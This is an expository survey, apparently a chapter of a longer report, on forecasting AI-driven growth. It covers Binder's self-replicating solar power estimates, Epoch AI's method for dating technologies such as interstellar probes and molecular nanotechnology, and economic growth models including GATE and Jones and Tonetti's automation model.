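Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose capital could produce its own value in a year, but each new machine took three months to start working. The growth rate r would satisfy r = e^(−0.25r), which gives about 0.82 a year. If capital became twenty times as productive, the equation would be r = 20e^(−0.25r) and the growth rate would be about 5.3 a year, only 6.5 times as high. Industry can't double very rapidly through more productive capital alone; construction also has to get faster.

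### A power system that rebuilds itself in weeks

The fourth part no longer assumes existing methods and estimates how fast one sector, energy, could grow with much better engineering. Binder uses the energy payback time, which is the time a power system takes to produce the energy used to make it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that gets all its energy from such panels can't grow faster than 1/10 per day, even if nothing else limits growth. Its doubling time is therefore at least ln 2/0.1 ≈ 7 days.

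Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them, mostly because manufacturers build them to last twenty-five years. Binder designed a system that has to last only one year. Its panels are plastic films that weigh about 100 grams per square metre, and robots would unroll them on the ground and fasten them with steel staples. The light-absorbing layers are perovskites, crystals that absorb light so well that each layer needs to be only half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust.

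If the system has to supply power at night and send it 1,000 kilometres, the energy costs are as follows:

| Part of the system | Energy to make it, per watt supplied | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

Moving the electricity takes much more energy than collecting it. Without storage or long transmission lines, the system would take less than two days to generate the energy used to build it. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for making each material from what is in the ground and air. If industry reached those minimums, the system with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission would take 3.4 days to generate the energy used to build it.

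These figures leave out the energy used to build the factories, smelters and trucks that make the system. That energy would be a negligible share of the total if the equipment ran for decades, but in a fast-growing economy most of the equipment is new and has produced very little. Binder gives each kind of equipment a breakeven time, the number of days it must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. For example, an aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 million MJ to build and has about 62 million MJ passing through it each year, so it breaks even after 16 days.

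If the economy grows at rate r per day, the average age of its equipment is 1/r days. A step with a payback time of t days and a breakeven time of b days then contributes t × (1 + br) days to the total. Adding up all the steps gives a payback time of 10.4 + 154r days, where 154 is the sum of t × b. The growth rate can't exceed one divided by this payback time, so at the limit

10.4r + 154r² = 1,

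r = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154) ≈ 0.054 per day.

The power system can therefore double in ln 2/0.054 ≈ 13 days at best. If the equipment took no energy to make, the doubling time would be about 7 days. Including the time needed to build factories and process materials raises the 13-day estimate to 16 days. With factories like today's instead of Binder's lighter ones, but without those delays, the doubling time would be 32 days.

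The calculation relies on technology that nobody has built at this scale. A catalyst in the batteries has to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Binder used the AI model Claude to help design the system and to estimate how large the factories would be and how long they would take to build. He thinks a payback time of around ten days is fairly robust because the costs are spread over many parts, so a few wrong estimates would change it by less than the overall uncertainty. Other engineers would still need to check the design before anyone could rely on it.

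### Why the whole economy would be slower

The 13-day figure assumes that the power system has unlimited machinery, chips and robots, as long as it supplies the energy to make the equipment that builds it. A real economy would also need to make those things from steel, machine tools and electronics, and expanding production of each takes time. Every sector has its own payback time, and the economy can't grow faster than the slowest sector allows. Adding requirements to the calculation can therefore lower the maximum growth rate but not raise it.

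Using the input-output tables, Binder finds that with today's technology, oil and gas extraction takes longest of any sector to reproduce itself, with a payback time of 0.11 years. This limit alone would allow a growth rate of 9 a year, but the whole economy can grow at only 1.15. When he replaces fossil fuels with present-day solar power, the two rates are much closer, with a single-sector limit of 0.64 and a whole-economy rate of 0.48. So a limit for one sector may be nearly right for the whole economy or several times too high, and finding out which requires studying the other sectors.

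Cheaper energy alone would not let the whole economy double in weeks. Binder calculates that if all energy were free and the rest of today's technology stayed the same, the growth rate would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, and the economy would still take five to six months to double. Doubling in weeks would also require steelmaking, machine tools, robots and chip factories to improve nearly as much as he assumes solar power does. He thinks mining and smelting probably wouldn't slow growth much, but robots, vehicles and chips plausibly could, because they depend on long chains of suppliers.

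Such fast growth couldn't last long on Earth anyway. Starting from 18 terawatts, roughly the world's present power use, fewer than nine doublings would cover all land with solar panels. At 16 days per doubling, this would take about four and a half months.

### Chips, ores and oil

Some readers of the series thought semiconductors would be the main obstacle. The most advanced chips require complex machines with long delivery times, and more money might not speed up production of those machines much. Binder, replying as djbinder, said that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could offset the delays by expanding the chip industry more. He admitted that he hadn't examined chips in detail and that his tables might hide the problem by including chips in a larger sector. He accepted that growth could slow considerably if AI workers needed a thousand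 times as much computing power as he assumed, at least until AI became more efficient.

Binder's reply is more convincing for an economy that has already adjusted than for the first few years. The tables group very different products into one sector, and he represents robot production by a mixture of the machinery, electronics, vehicle and electrical industries. If all advanced chips depend on one kind of machine that takes two years to make, an average over the electronics industry wouldn't show it. Older kinds of chip would be easier to produce in large numbers, so it matters a lot whether robots could run on them.

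Minerals look like a less serious constraint. Mining accounts for about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost have little effect on growth. Copper is the hardest case among the major metals because miners have already extracted most of the rich ore. Binder estimates that if the economy grew tenfold, copper mining would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. Much poorer ore could take at least a hundred times as much energy to process, but aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment. The solar design would run into shortages sooner. Beyond about 100 terawatts, it would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium, so producers would have to extract iodine from seawater and find a design without caesium.

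Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. An economy several times today's size would therefore need another energy source. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning so much of them would do enormous damage to the climate. If the economy switched to solar or nuclear power at today's costs, doubling it would take closer to two years than one.

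Davidson and Hadshar also expect people to get around shortages. In a version of *The Industrial Explosion* open to reader comments, they argue that limited resources have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes and better ways to mine. One reader objected that for most of history, population grew until land and food ran short. This is fair, and the modern record covers an economy that took decades to double. Binder's estimates for each material are better evidence, since they show how much is left and how much a larger economy would need.

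### People who still have to work, buy and give permission

Companies may keep people for the last few per cent of the work, as Lee expects. Binder replies that this would not prevent rapid growth. If people had to do one task in twenty, everyone who used to do the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, this growth would take more than four years, and engineers could work on automating the last task in the meantime.

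The two positions are compatible. An economy that always needed a few human mechanics would never be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, but it could still become many times larger than today's. Binder's argument assumes that people can learn the remaining jobs and are willing to move for them. If those jobs required years of training, the shortage would begin much earlier.

Demand would be plentiful for the first few doublings of output, although a reader of the series questioned who would want so much, since people need only so many cars and other goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Even if people consumed half of what the economy made, both output and consumption would double every 20 months.

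After that, growth would depend on what the owners of the machines wanted. They might keep building because they feared their rivals. If two equally large countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much after two years. If production doubled every year, a country that began two years before its rivals would have four times their output. Binder expects much of the advantage to be military. But this reasoning doesn't apply if countries agree to limit the race or one of them has already won it.

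Binder applies the same argument to regulation. A state that banned automated factories would lose them to its neighbours, and a country that did so would fall behind economically and militarily, so he expects someone to allow them eventually. His fastest estimates assume no regulatory delays to construction. This is unlikely in most democracies, where people can object to a mine or a power line near their homes. Competition gives governments a strong reason to shorten these delays, but this may take years, and a few countries that controlled the supply of chips or robots could delay everyone else.

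Vasco Grilo objects more generally, in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), that Binder has shown an industrial explosion is possible but has said "very little about its likelihood". This is largely correct, because Binder calculates what would happen if robots could replace all workers and somebody wanted industry to grow as fast as possible. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens.

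A forecaster dating the industrial explosion therefore has to estimate those conditions separately. Suppose they give a 50% chance that full automation is possible by 2040, and a 60% chance that governments and owners would then choose rapid growth. The chance that both conditions hold is only 30%, even if all of Binder's calculations are correct.

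## Dating a single technology: nanotechnology and space probes

A forecaster can use Binder's growth rates to estimate how quickly factories could multiply, but not when anyone will invent a particular machine. That requires studying the machine itself, and JS Denain and Anson Ho argued in a July 2026 essay published by Epoch AI that almost nobody does. (Epoch AI notes that the views are theirs alone.) Denain and Ho know of only one public attempt that makes its assumptions about AI explicit, Binder's design for a solar power system that rebuilds itself in weeks.

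An example is Cotra's forecast of "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two of superhuman AI. The argument for it is that AI would improve very quickly once it took over AI research, and that enough brilliant workers could then build almost anything in a couple of years. Epoch AI finds the first claim plausible. Whether the second holds depends on the technology, since a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe no matter who does the work.

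### Three steps

Epoch AI proposes that a few researchers work through individual technologies as follows:

1. Pick a technology and define it concretely. "Interstellar travel" is too vague. A better target is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AI can do. For example, each system might replace one remote worker and run on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. The forecaster could also specify how many systems there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control.
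3. Estimate how long these systems would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The forecaster can then change the second step, say from AIs that think at human speed to AIs that think a hundred times faster, and see how far the date moves.

Forecasts of gross domestic product (GDP) are a poor substitute for dating individual technologies. If GDP grew a hundredfold, people might have spread to other stars, or they might just own many more houses and cars. Epoch AI points out that real GDP growth could even fall during full automation while production was growing extremely fast in every ordinary sense.

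### A probe for every galaxy

The closest existing work is exploratory engineering, which Armstrong and Sandberg define in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) as working out which techniques fit known physics and could plausibly come within human reach. They were interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is likely to arise. To show that an advanced civilisation could easily travel between galaxies, they worked out how humanity might do it.

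Armstrong and Sandberg make two general assumptions: that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that machines can take over any task people can perform. The first supports their design for the replicator, the part of the probe that must arrive and copy itself. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, yet each contains what it needs to grow into an oak, which is in effect a solar-powered factory for acorns. They therefore allow 30 grams for a replicator with an AI and manipulator arms. Their upper limit is 500 tons, from a cautious 1980 design by Robert Freitas that would need 500 years to copy itself.

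The probe also has to stop, so most of its mass at launch is fuel. The relativistic rocket equation is

Δv = c × tanh(u × ln(m₀/m₁)),

where Δv is the speed it has to lose, c is the speed of light, m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after burning the fuel, and u is the exhaust speed as a fraction of c. For a nuclear fission rocket they use u = 0.0397. Stopping from half the speed of light then requires ln(m₀/m₁) = 0.549/0.0397 ≈ 13.8, a mass ratio of about a million, so a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of about 31 tonnes. If the exhaust were 10% slower, the probe would weigh about 140 tonnes.

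Launching enough probes for every reachable galaxy takes an enormous amount of power. Armstrong and Sandberg propose getting it from a Dyson swarm, a large number of separate mirrors and generators orbiting the Sun, built by taking Mercury apart for material. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would make a layer of iron about half a millimetre thick. Overcoming the planet's gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes.

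Mining starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of the power goes to launching material into space, half of that material is usable, and each batch takes five years to become working collectors in orbit. The new collectors send power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. On these figures, a square kilometre of collectors delivers about 3 gigawatts, enough to launch the material for about 670 more square kilometres in five years. Repeating that multiplication six times would produce more than enough collectors to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

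Because the growth is exponential, moderate errors in most of these numbers barely change the schedule. The time per batch matters much more. They assume it is five years, without deriving that figure from any design. If each batch took ten years, the whole job would take nearly twice as long.

Finally, fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate objects with magnets, fire the probes with at least 50% efficiency. The slower probes are sent in pairs, but the fastest are sent in groups of 40 because a speck of dust could destroy one.

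| How the probe stops | Mass at launch | Speed, as a share of light speed | Number of probes | Energy in joules | Time using the whole swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 231 million | 1.1 × 10^29 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 1.5 billion | 1.4 × 10^30 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 165 billion | 5.3 × 10^29 | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 165 billion | 9.1 × 10^28 | 24 minutes |

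Probes without rockets would work only for the most distant galaxies, where the expansion of the universe would slow them before they arrived. With 500-ton replicators instead of 30-gram ones, the launches would take about 750 to 11,400 years. That is still short enough on a cosmic scale for the Fermi argument, but it would make a great difference to forecasts for this century.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the weakest. They expect about one probe in 31 to survive the longest journeys at 99% of light speed. The number of probes needed rises exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise the number from 31 per galaxy to more than 700 trillion.

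### What the 31 years leave out

The calculation gives good reason to think that known physics permits the project. But the 31 years begin with automated mines and factories already working on Mercury, and nobody has designed those or the replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg also give little technical detail about the launchers. They say the project could start within decades, but they also place self-replicators and AI somewhere in "the next few millennia". They acknowledge that estimating when or whether anyone could build such machines is much harder than checking them against physics.

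A forecaster would have to add the time to invent, test and deliver all this equipment, though AI might greatly shorten that time. But if Cotra's "near-light-speed spacecraft" refers to this project, a year or two would still be far too short unless the five-year construction cycle also shrank enormously.

Her claim is easier to defend if it means one small probe. Accelerating one kilogram to 99% of light speed with a launcher that is 50% efficient would take about 1.1 × 10^18 joules, or 17 hours of the world's present energy use. Launching one 35-tonne fission probe would take about 20 months of that energy use. A first probe therefore wouldn't need a Dyson swarm, but it would still need a launcher unlike anything that exists.

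In 2016 the investor Yuri Milner announced a more modest plan, Breakthrough Starshot, to push tiny probes to 20% of light speed with lasers. *Voyage to Nowhere* (Scoles, 2025) reports that the project has since quietly disappeared. Its fate is weak evidence about what superhuman engineers could do, but it illustrates that a feasible-looking plan is a poor guide to when a technology will arrive.

### Nanotechnology on the computer and in the laboratory

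Molecular nanotechnology needs a careful definition too, because bacteria are already tiny machines that copy themselves. The post *grey goo is unlikely* defines nanobots as microscopic self-replicators that work in a fundamentally different way from living things and have an advantage because of it. This rules out some proposals, such as a microscopic 3D printer that melts its material, because large temperature differences don't last at that scale.

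The best-known proposal comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who argued in the early 1990s for building factories at the molecular scale. Tiny belts, gears and arms would assemble products molecule by molecule, and these products could include more factories. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a physicist who writes as titotal traced researchers' attempts to build such a factory.

In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration. They chose to build with diamond and similar materials for their strength, and planned to place atoms by mechanical force, a method called mechanosynthesis. The plan had four stages: show that the method works, build complex structures with it, run many tools in parallel, and build a factory that can copy itself. The group expected to finish the first three by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

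One of its simulations modeled a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Friction can't hold single atoms, so the tool has to bond to the carbon and then break the bond at the right moment. Lowering the pair onto the surface released about 3 electronvolts (eV) of energy, so that step was easy. Pulling the tool away took about 5 eV, and it took less energy for the carbon to come away with the tool than to stay on the surface. Placement failed four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon one. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. In the simulations, two of these tools also fused if the carbon pairs they carried touched.

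Only one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. It started work in 2008, and after ten months on diamond it had a few blurred images from an atomic force microscope, which feels a surface with a very sharp tip. When the tip lost its shape on silicon, the team could restore it by pressing it gently into the sample. Diamond was too hard for that, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Without clear images, nobody could tell whether an atom had gone where it should. The team turned to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch, but the collaboration faded in the early 2010s without having placed any carbon on diamond.

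titotal expects Drexler's kind of factory to take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if anyone can build it at all. Moriarty's experience is stronger evidence against diamond than against nanotechnology in general. Chemists have made molecular axles and lifts, and a British team has built a molecular arm that uses chemistry instead of mechanical force to pick up a cargo molecule and set it down elsewhere. Other researchers fold DNA into tiny containers, and one group used a DNA device against tumours in mice.

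These alternatives might be easier to make than diamond machines, but they would also offer less of an improvement on biology. Muireall, a commenter on the post, pointed out that much of diamond's appeal is its stiffness, which should let a machine place every atom precisely. Softer machines would rely more on molecules drifting into place and would have to repair frequent mistakes, as cells do.

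### What a million AIs could speed up

Kokotajlo, replying to titotal, accepted that ordinary human research probably wouldn't produce such factories within a lifetime, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He thought a general-purpose nanofactory was about 95% likely to be physically possible in some material, and 80% likely in a diamond-like one. He also thought a galaxy full of superintelligences could certainly build anything possible in a million years. The disagreement is therefore about how many ideas, simulations and experiments the job takes, and whether a million AIs could supply them quickly enough. Kokotajlo guessed there was about a 50% chance that they could, and admitted that he had no real basis for the number.

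His opponent put the chance that a diamond factory is possible at no more than 10%, but was over 95% sure that people could in principle make something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria. So the two mostly agree about what is possible if the material doesn't have to be diamond, but disagree about how long the laboratory work would take.

AI would help much more with some parts of that work than with others.

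| Part of the work | What limits its pace | Effect of more AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing tools and reactions | Number and skill of researchers | Large |
| Interpreting images and steering tips | Software and attention | Large |
| Simulating reactions | Computing power and methods | Only through better methods |
| Preparing samples and repairing tips | Laboratories and equipment | Small until somebody builds more |
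| Experiments that depend on earlier results | Time each experiment takes | Small |

Simulations benefit less from extra computing power than one might expect. With a very accurate standard method, the computation required grows roughly as the seventh power of the system's size, so a thousand times more computing power can simulate a system only 1,000^(1/7) ≈ 2.7 times as large. Faster methods exist, but their errors can be larger than the energy differences that determine whether an atom stays in place. AI might learn a shortcut, as AlphaFold did for proteins, but nobody has a comparable collection of experimental results for placing atoms on diamond.

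Experiments are therefore the most likely constraint. In titotal's view, people in laboratories would work at human speed, and a laboratory without people would take years to build. Kokotajlo replied that AIs could direct laboratory workers much more efficiently, and that if a whole country cooperated, an automated laboratory might take less than a year to build, or perhaps a couple of years, and no more than a few.

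A simple model shows what each of them would have to establish. Let B be the time to build the laboratory, n the number of rounds of experiment that must follow one another, e the length of each experiment, d the time people would spend thinking between rounds, and s the factor by which AI shortens that thinking. The total time is

T = B + n × (e + d/s).

Suppose developing a technology takes people 200 rounds of work, each with 10 days of experiment and 20 days of thought (all these figures are invented). In an existing laboratory, they would take about 16 years. AIs that think a hundred times faster would take 5.6 years in the same laboratory. If the AIs first spent a year building a laboratory that cut each experiment to two days, they would finish in 2.2 years, including the year of building. Making the AIs think another hundred times faster would then save only about 40 days.

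More AIs could still help by choosing better experiments, or by testing many materials at once so that fewer rounds are needed in sequence. But if the work needs 2,000 rounds instead of 200, even the AIs with the fast laboratory take 13 years. Cotra's year or two therefore requires a short sequence of quick experiments, while Lee's guess that AI might need decades to develop a new kind of technology would fit a long sequence. Neither Cotra nor Lee estimates how many rounds the work would need.

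### Can anyone model superintelligence?

Epoch AI suggests modelling AIs weaker than superintelligence. Suppose a forecaster could show that a billion AIs, each as good as top human experts at nearly every kind of thinking, would develop molecular nanotechnology within three years. A billion smarter AIs could surely do it too, even if nobody could say how. This approach is meant to address the objection that forecasters can't predict what superintelligence will do, any more than a chess beginner can predict a grandmaster's moves.

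This method could support Cotra's claim but couldn't refute it, because even if the weaker AIs needed thirty years, smarter ones might need only three. Epoch AI thinks a negative result would still focus the debate on which abilities would make smarter AIs faster. To show that a year or two is too short, a forecaster would need to identify a limit that intelligence can't remove, such as a minimum number of experiments that each take a minimum amount of time.

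Epoch AI also answers critics who say exploratory engineering never works. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. His equation shows why the fuel matters. Ignoring air and gravity losses, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 4.5 kilometres a second, roughly what liquid hydrogen and oxygen can achieve, must start about 12 times as heavy as it ends to reach Earth's escape velocity. At 2 kilometres a second, it must start 270 times as heavy. Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying telephone and television signals through three satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before this became practical.

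Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples to make its point, and says the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. It adds that futurists' forecasts have a better record than people assume, and that it is easier to show a plausible route to a technology than to predict when it will exist.

That last defence is fair to Tsiolkovsky and Clarke, whose calculations established feasibility but not a date. It gives less support to the third of Epoch AI's steps when a forecaster uses that step to estimate time. The Nanofactory Collaboration had a route and a schedule, but it got stuck on the first stage because of a problem with microscope tips that no simulation had revealed. A forecast for nanotechnology would probably improve more from asking experimenters like Moriarty how many rounds of work each stage might take than from further argument about how clever the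 AIs will be.

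## Models of the whole economy

Studying one machine can show when it might exist, but when most paid work will end and how fast incomes will grow depend on everything an economy produces. To estimate these milestones, economists use growth models, which are equations linking output to the workers, machines and ideas that produce it. With a model that includes AI, a forecaster can estimate when machines will do a given share of tasks, when growth will pass 30% a year, and what share of income will go to workers. Forecasters often call growth above 30% explosive, since at 30% output doubles about every 2.6 years.

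### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, published an early model of this kind at Open Philanthropy in 2023. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably adopt the AI within about a year if they made it a priority. This period mostly comes before the AI Futures Model's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence.

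In its simplest form, the calculation is

length of takeoff = Δ / g,

where Δ is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute that separate the two levels of AI, and g is the number of tenfold increases per year. Davidson's central guess for Δ was about four. At one tenfold increase a year, takeoff would last four years. But he expected progress to speed up along the way, as AI attracted more investment and took over more research. If the first two increases took a year each and the next two took six months each, takeoff would last three years.

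Davidson gave about a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, 50% for less than three years, and 80% for less than ten. These estimates assume that scaling up and improving current methods can lead to full automation. Nobody has a good way to measure Δ, and doubling it would roughly double the wait. The estimates also concern what AI could do, so slow adoption by firms would delay the economic effects.

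### From chips to output

Epoch AI built Davidson's gap into a fuller model, *GATE* (2025), which is short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It connects investment in AI to automation, automation to output, and output back to investment. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, depends on C, the effective compute behind the largest AI system:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(C\*/C) / Δ).

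Here C\* is the effective compute needed to automate everything, and f₀ is the share of tasks already automated when the gap begins. If f₀ is 20% and Δ is four, each tenfold increase in C automates another 20% of tasks.

Total output, Y, is then

Y = A × W^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ,

where W is the amount of work done, K is physical capital, F is anything in fixed supply, such as land, and A is the general level of technology. The exponents say how much each input matters. To get W, the model combines the amounts of work done on every task:

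W = (average of Wᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Wᵢ is the number of people working on task i plus, if AI can do the task, the number of workers that the computing power used on it can replace. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. GATE always sets σ below 1, so a shortage of any task holds back the rest.

In the model, each unit of added capital also costs more when the capital stock expands faster. Adding an amount I to a stock K costs I + aI²/(2K), where a is a parameter measured in years. If a is 2 (an invented figure), adding 10% to the stock within a year costs 11% of the stock's value, but doubling it within a year costs 200%.

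GATE produces a path for each variable under settings the user chooses, rather than a single date. If the gap Δ is four orders of magnitude and effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI goes from automating 20% of tasks (f₀) to all of them in four years. Davidson's formula gives the same result, but this isn't independent evidence because both calculations use the same gap.

GATE assumes that a planner with perfect foresight divides output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to make people as well off as possible in the long run. Real companies invest less in research because competitors get some of the benefit, and they don't know whether automation will stall at, say, 80%. Users can add both effects to the model, which slows growth. Without them, GATE's results show how fast the economy could change more than how fast it probably will.

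GATE makes two other simplifications that affect its dates. It keeps A constant, so AI never speeds up research in medicine, materials or any other field outside AI, and growth in the model is too slow. It also treats plumbing and accounting as the same kind of task, so a large enough training run automates plumbing without anyone building a robot. If robots lag behind software, as Lee expects, GATE's date for full automation will be too early.

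### When one task in ten still needs people

Economists use the term weak links for tasks that limit output however abundant everything else becomes. Suppose production consists of ten equally important tasks, each starting at an output of 1, and AI automates nine of them. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, and total output follows

1/Y = 0.9/x + 0.1/h,

where x is the output of each automated task and h is the output of the task that people still do. If h stays at 1, the results are:

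| Output of each automated task | Total output | Share of income going to the human task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100% |

Total output approaches a maximum of ten times its original level. Making the automated tasks a hundred times as productive already achieves 92% of that maximum. As the automated tasks become abundant, their price falls, so nearly all income goes to whoever does the scarce task (last column). Labour's share of income can therefore rise during automation, though in this example a tenth of the workers would earn it and the rest would have lost their jobs.

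The tenfold limit holds only if the displaced workers stay out of the remaining task. If they all moved into it and did it equally well, h would rise to 10 and the limit would become 100. GATE lets users choose between these extremes. For other values of σ, automating a share f of tasks without limit multiplies output by (1/(1−f))^(σ/(1−σ)) if nobody moves, and by (1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ)) if everybody does. With σ at 0.3 and nine tenths of tasks automated, output is multiplied by 2.7 or 27, so retraining could matter as much as the AI does to the eventual size of the economy.

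These limits restrict how large the economy can get but not how fast it gets there. An economy growing by 30% a year would take almost nine years to grow tenfold and between 17 and 18 years to grow a hundredfold. A forecaster could accept that weak links will always exist and still expect a decade of explosive growth, provided AI took over most tasks quickly.

### A slow explosion

How quickly that might happen is the subject of a model by two Stanford economists. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, base their forecast on how automation has affected the American economy since 1950. Their central equation is similar to GATE's:

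Y = Z × (∫ αᵢYᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with Yᵢ = kᵢKᵢ + lᵢLᵢ.

Each task i has a weight αᵢ, and either machines (Kᵢ) or workers (Lᵢ) can do it. Machines have productivity kᵢ at that task, workers have productivity lᵢ, and Z covers other sources of productivity. A firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They got these figures by asking ChatGPT to research when firms automated particular tasks, a method they call a "heroic measurement". They also find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened. By this account, most growth comes from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

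To forecast, they add a stock of ideas, Q, that makes machines better:

dQ/dt = q × R × Q^(−2),

where R is research spending and q is a constant. Better machines automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. They run the model once with machines improving as they have across American business, and again with machines everywhere improving as they have in the computer industry.

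| | Like past business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Annual growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Annual growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, if machines can do every task |

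Infinite income is physically impossible, so the last entry means that the equations stop working. The fast case also assumes that growth was twice its usual rate in 2020, which it was not. If the economy switched to that path in 2026, growth would approach 10% around 2046.

If the automation rates stayed constant, machines would do 90% of tasks in about 2061 in the slow case and 2039 in the fast one. In the model, the rates rise over time, so machines would reach 90% somewhat sooner.

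Labour's share of income was 58% in 2023, and its future depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, labour's share falls to zero. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, it rises towards 100%, and growth eventually drops to a low rate set by how fast people improve. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never disappears, labour keeps a little over 60% of income. In the slow case, growth is almost identical in all three versions for the next 75 years, so people could not use growth data to work out which future they were heading for.

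### How firm are these dates?

The long-run results are sensitive to small changes in Φ, a number that measures how strongly new ideas lead to more ideas through better machines and higher output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at Φn/(1 − Φ) if it is below 1, where n is population growth, which the model sets at 1% a year. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 and got a Φ of 1.40 for the slow case. By March they had lowered σ to 0.3 and revised other estimates, which reduced Φ to 0.95, so growth eventually levelled off at 19% a year instead of exploding. A Φ of 0.97 would have given 32%.

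The forecast for the next few decades changed much less. Income in 2060 was 19% above trend in the January version and 13% above it in March. But new estimates noticeably changed the fast case. By May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) showed growth in that case reaching 13%, which a critic of the model dates to 2040.

There is decent evidence for weak links. Most estimates of how easily capital can replace labour are between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ should be lower still, because those estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks. Computers also provide evidence. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. The share of American business income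 paid for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited automation of all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18% if σ is 0.3. This figure assumes that office workers don't take other jobs. If they all moved into the remaining work and did it as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48%, which is still far from explosive.

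Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. How they treat research may matter as much. Jones and Tonetti assume that research spending is a fixed share of output, so it grows only as fast as the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research effort to grow at least fivefold a year once AI can replace researchers. In the January version of Jones and Tonetti's model, a single 25% increase in research productivity raised output after twenty years from 4% above trend to 22% above trend. Anyone who expects AI to multiply research many times over should expect much earlier dates than the slow case gives, even if they agree about σ.

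Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) raises a different objection. It predicts robots with general human abilities by around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, calming a patient with dementia and playing professional sports. Bayesian Investor replies that AI will soon do whichever of these tasks the economy needs in order to grow. Growth does not depend on professional sports, for example, because factories can build more factories without them.

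This is a good point about industry, because the model makes every task essential to total output, while Binder's automated factories could multiply without kindergartens or sports teams. Official growth might look modest even as the production of machines grew extremely fast. The prediction about robots is less secure. Bayesian Investor argues that progress on cognitive tests will carry over to physical work and that only ordinary engineering remains, but Lee disputes this. If Lee is right, the weak links will be tasks done by people for decades to come.

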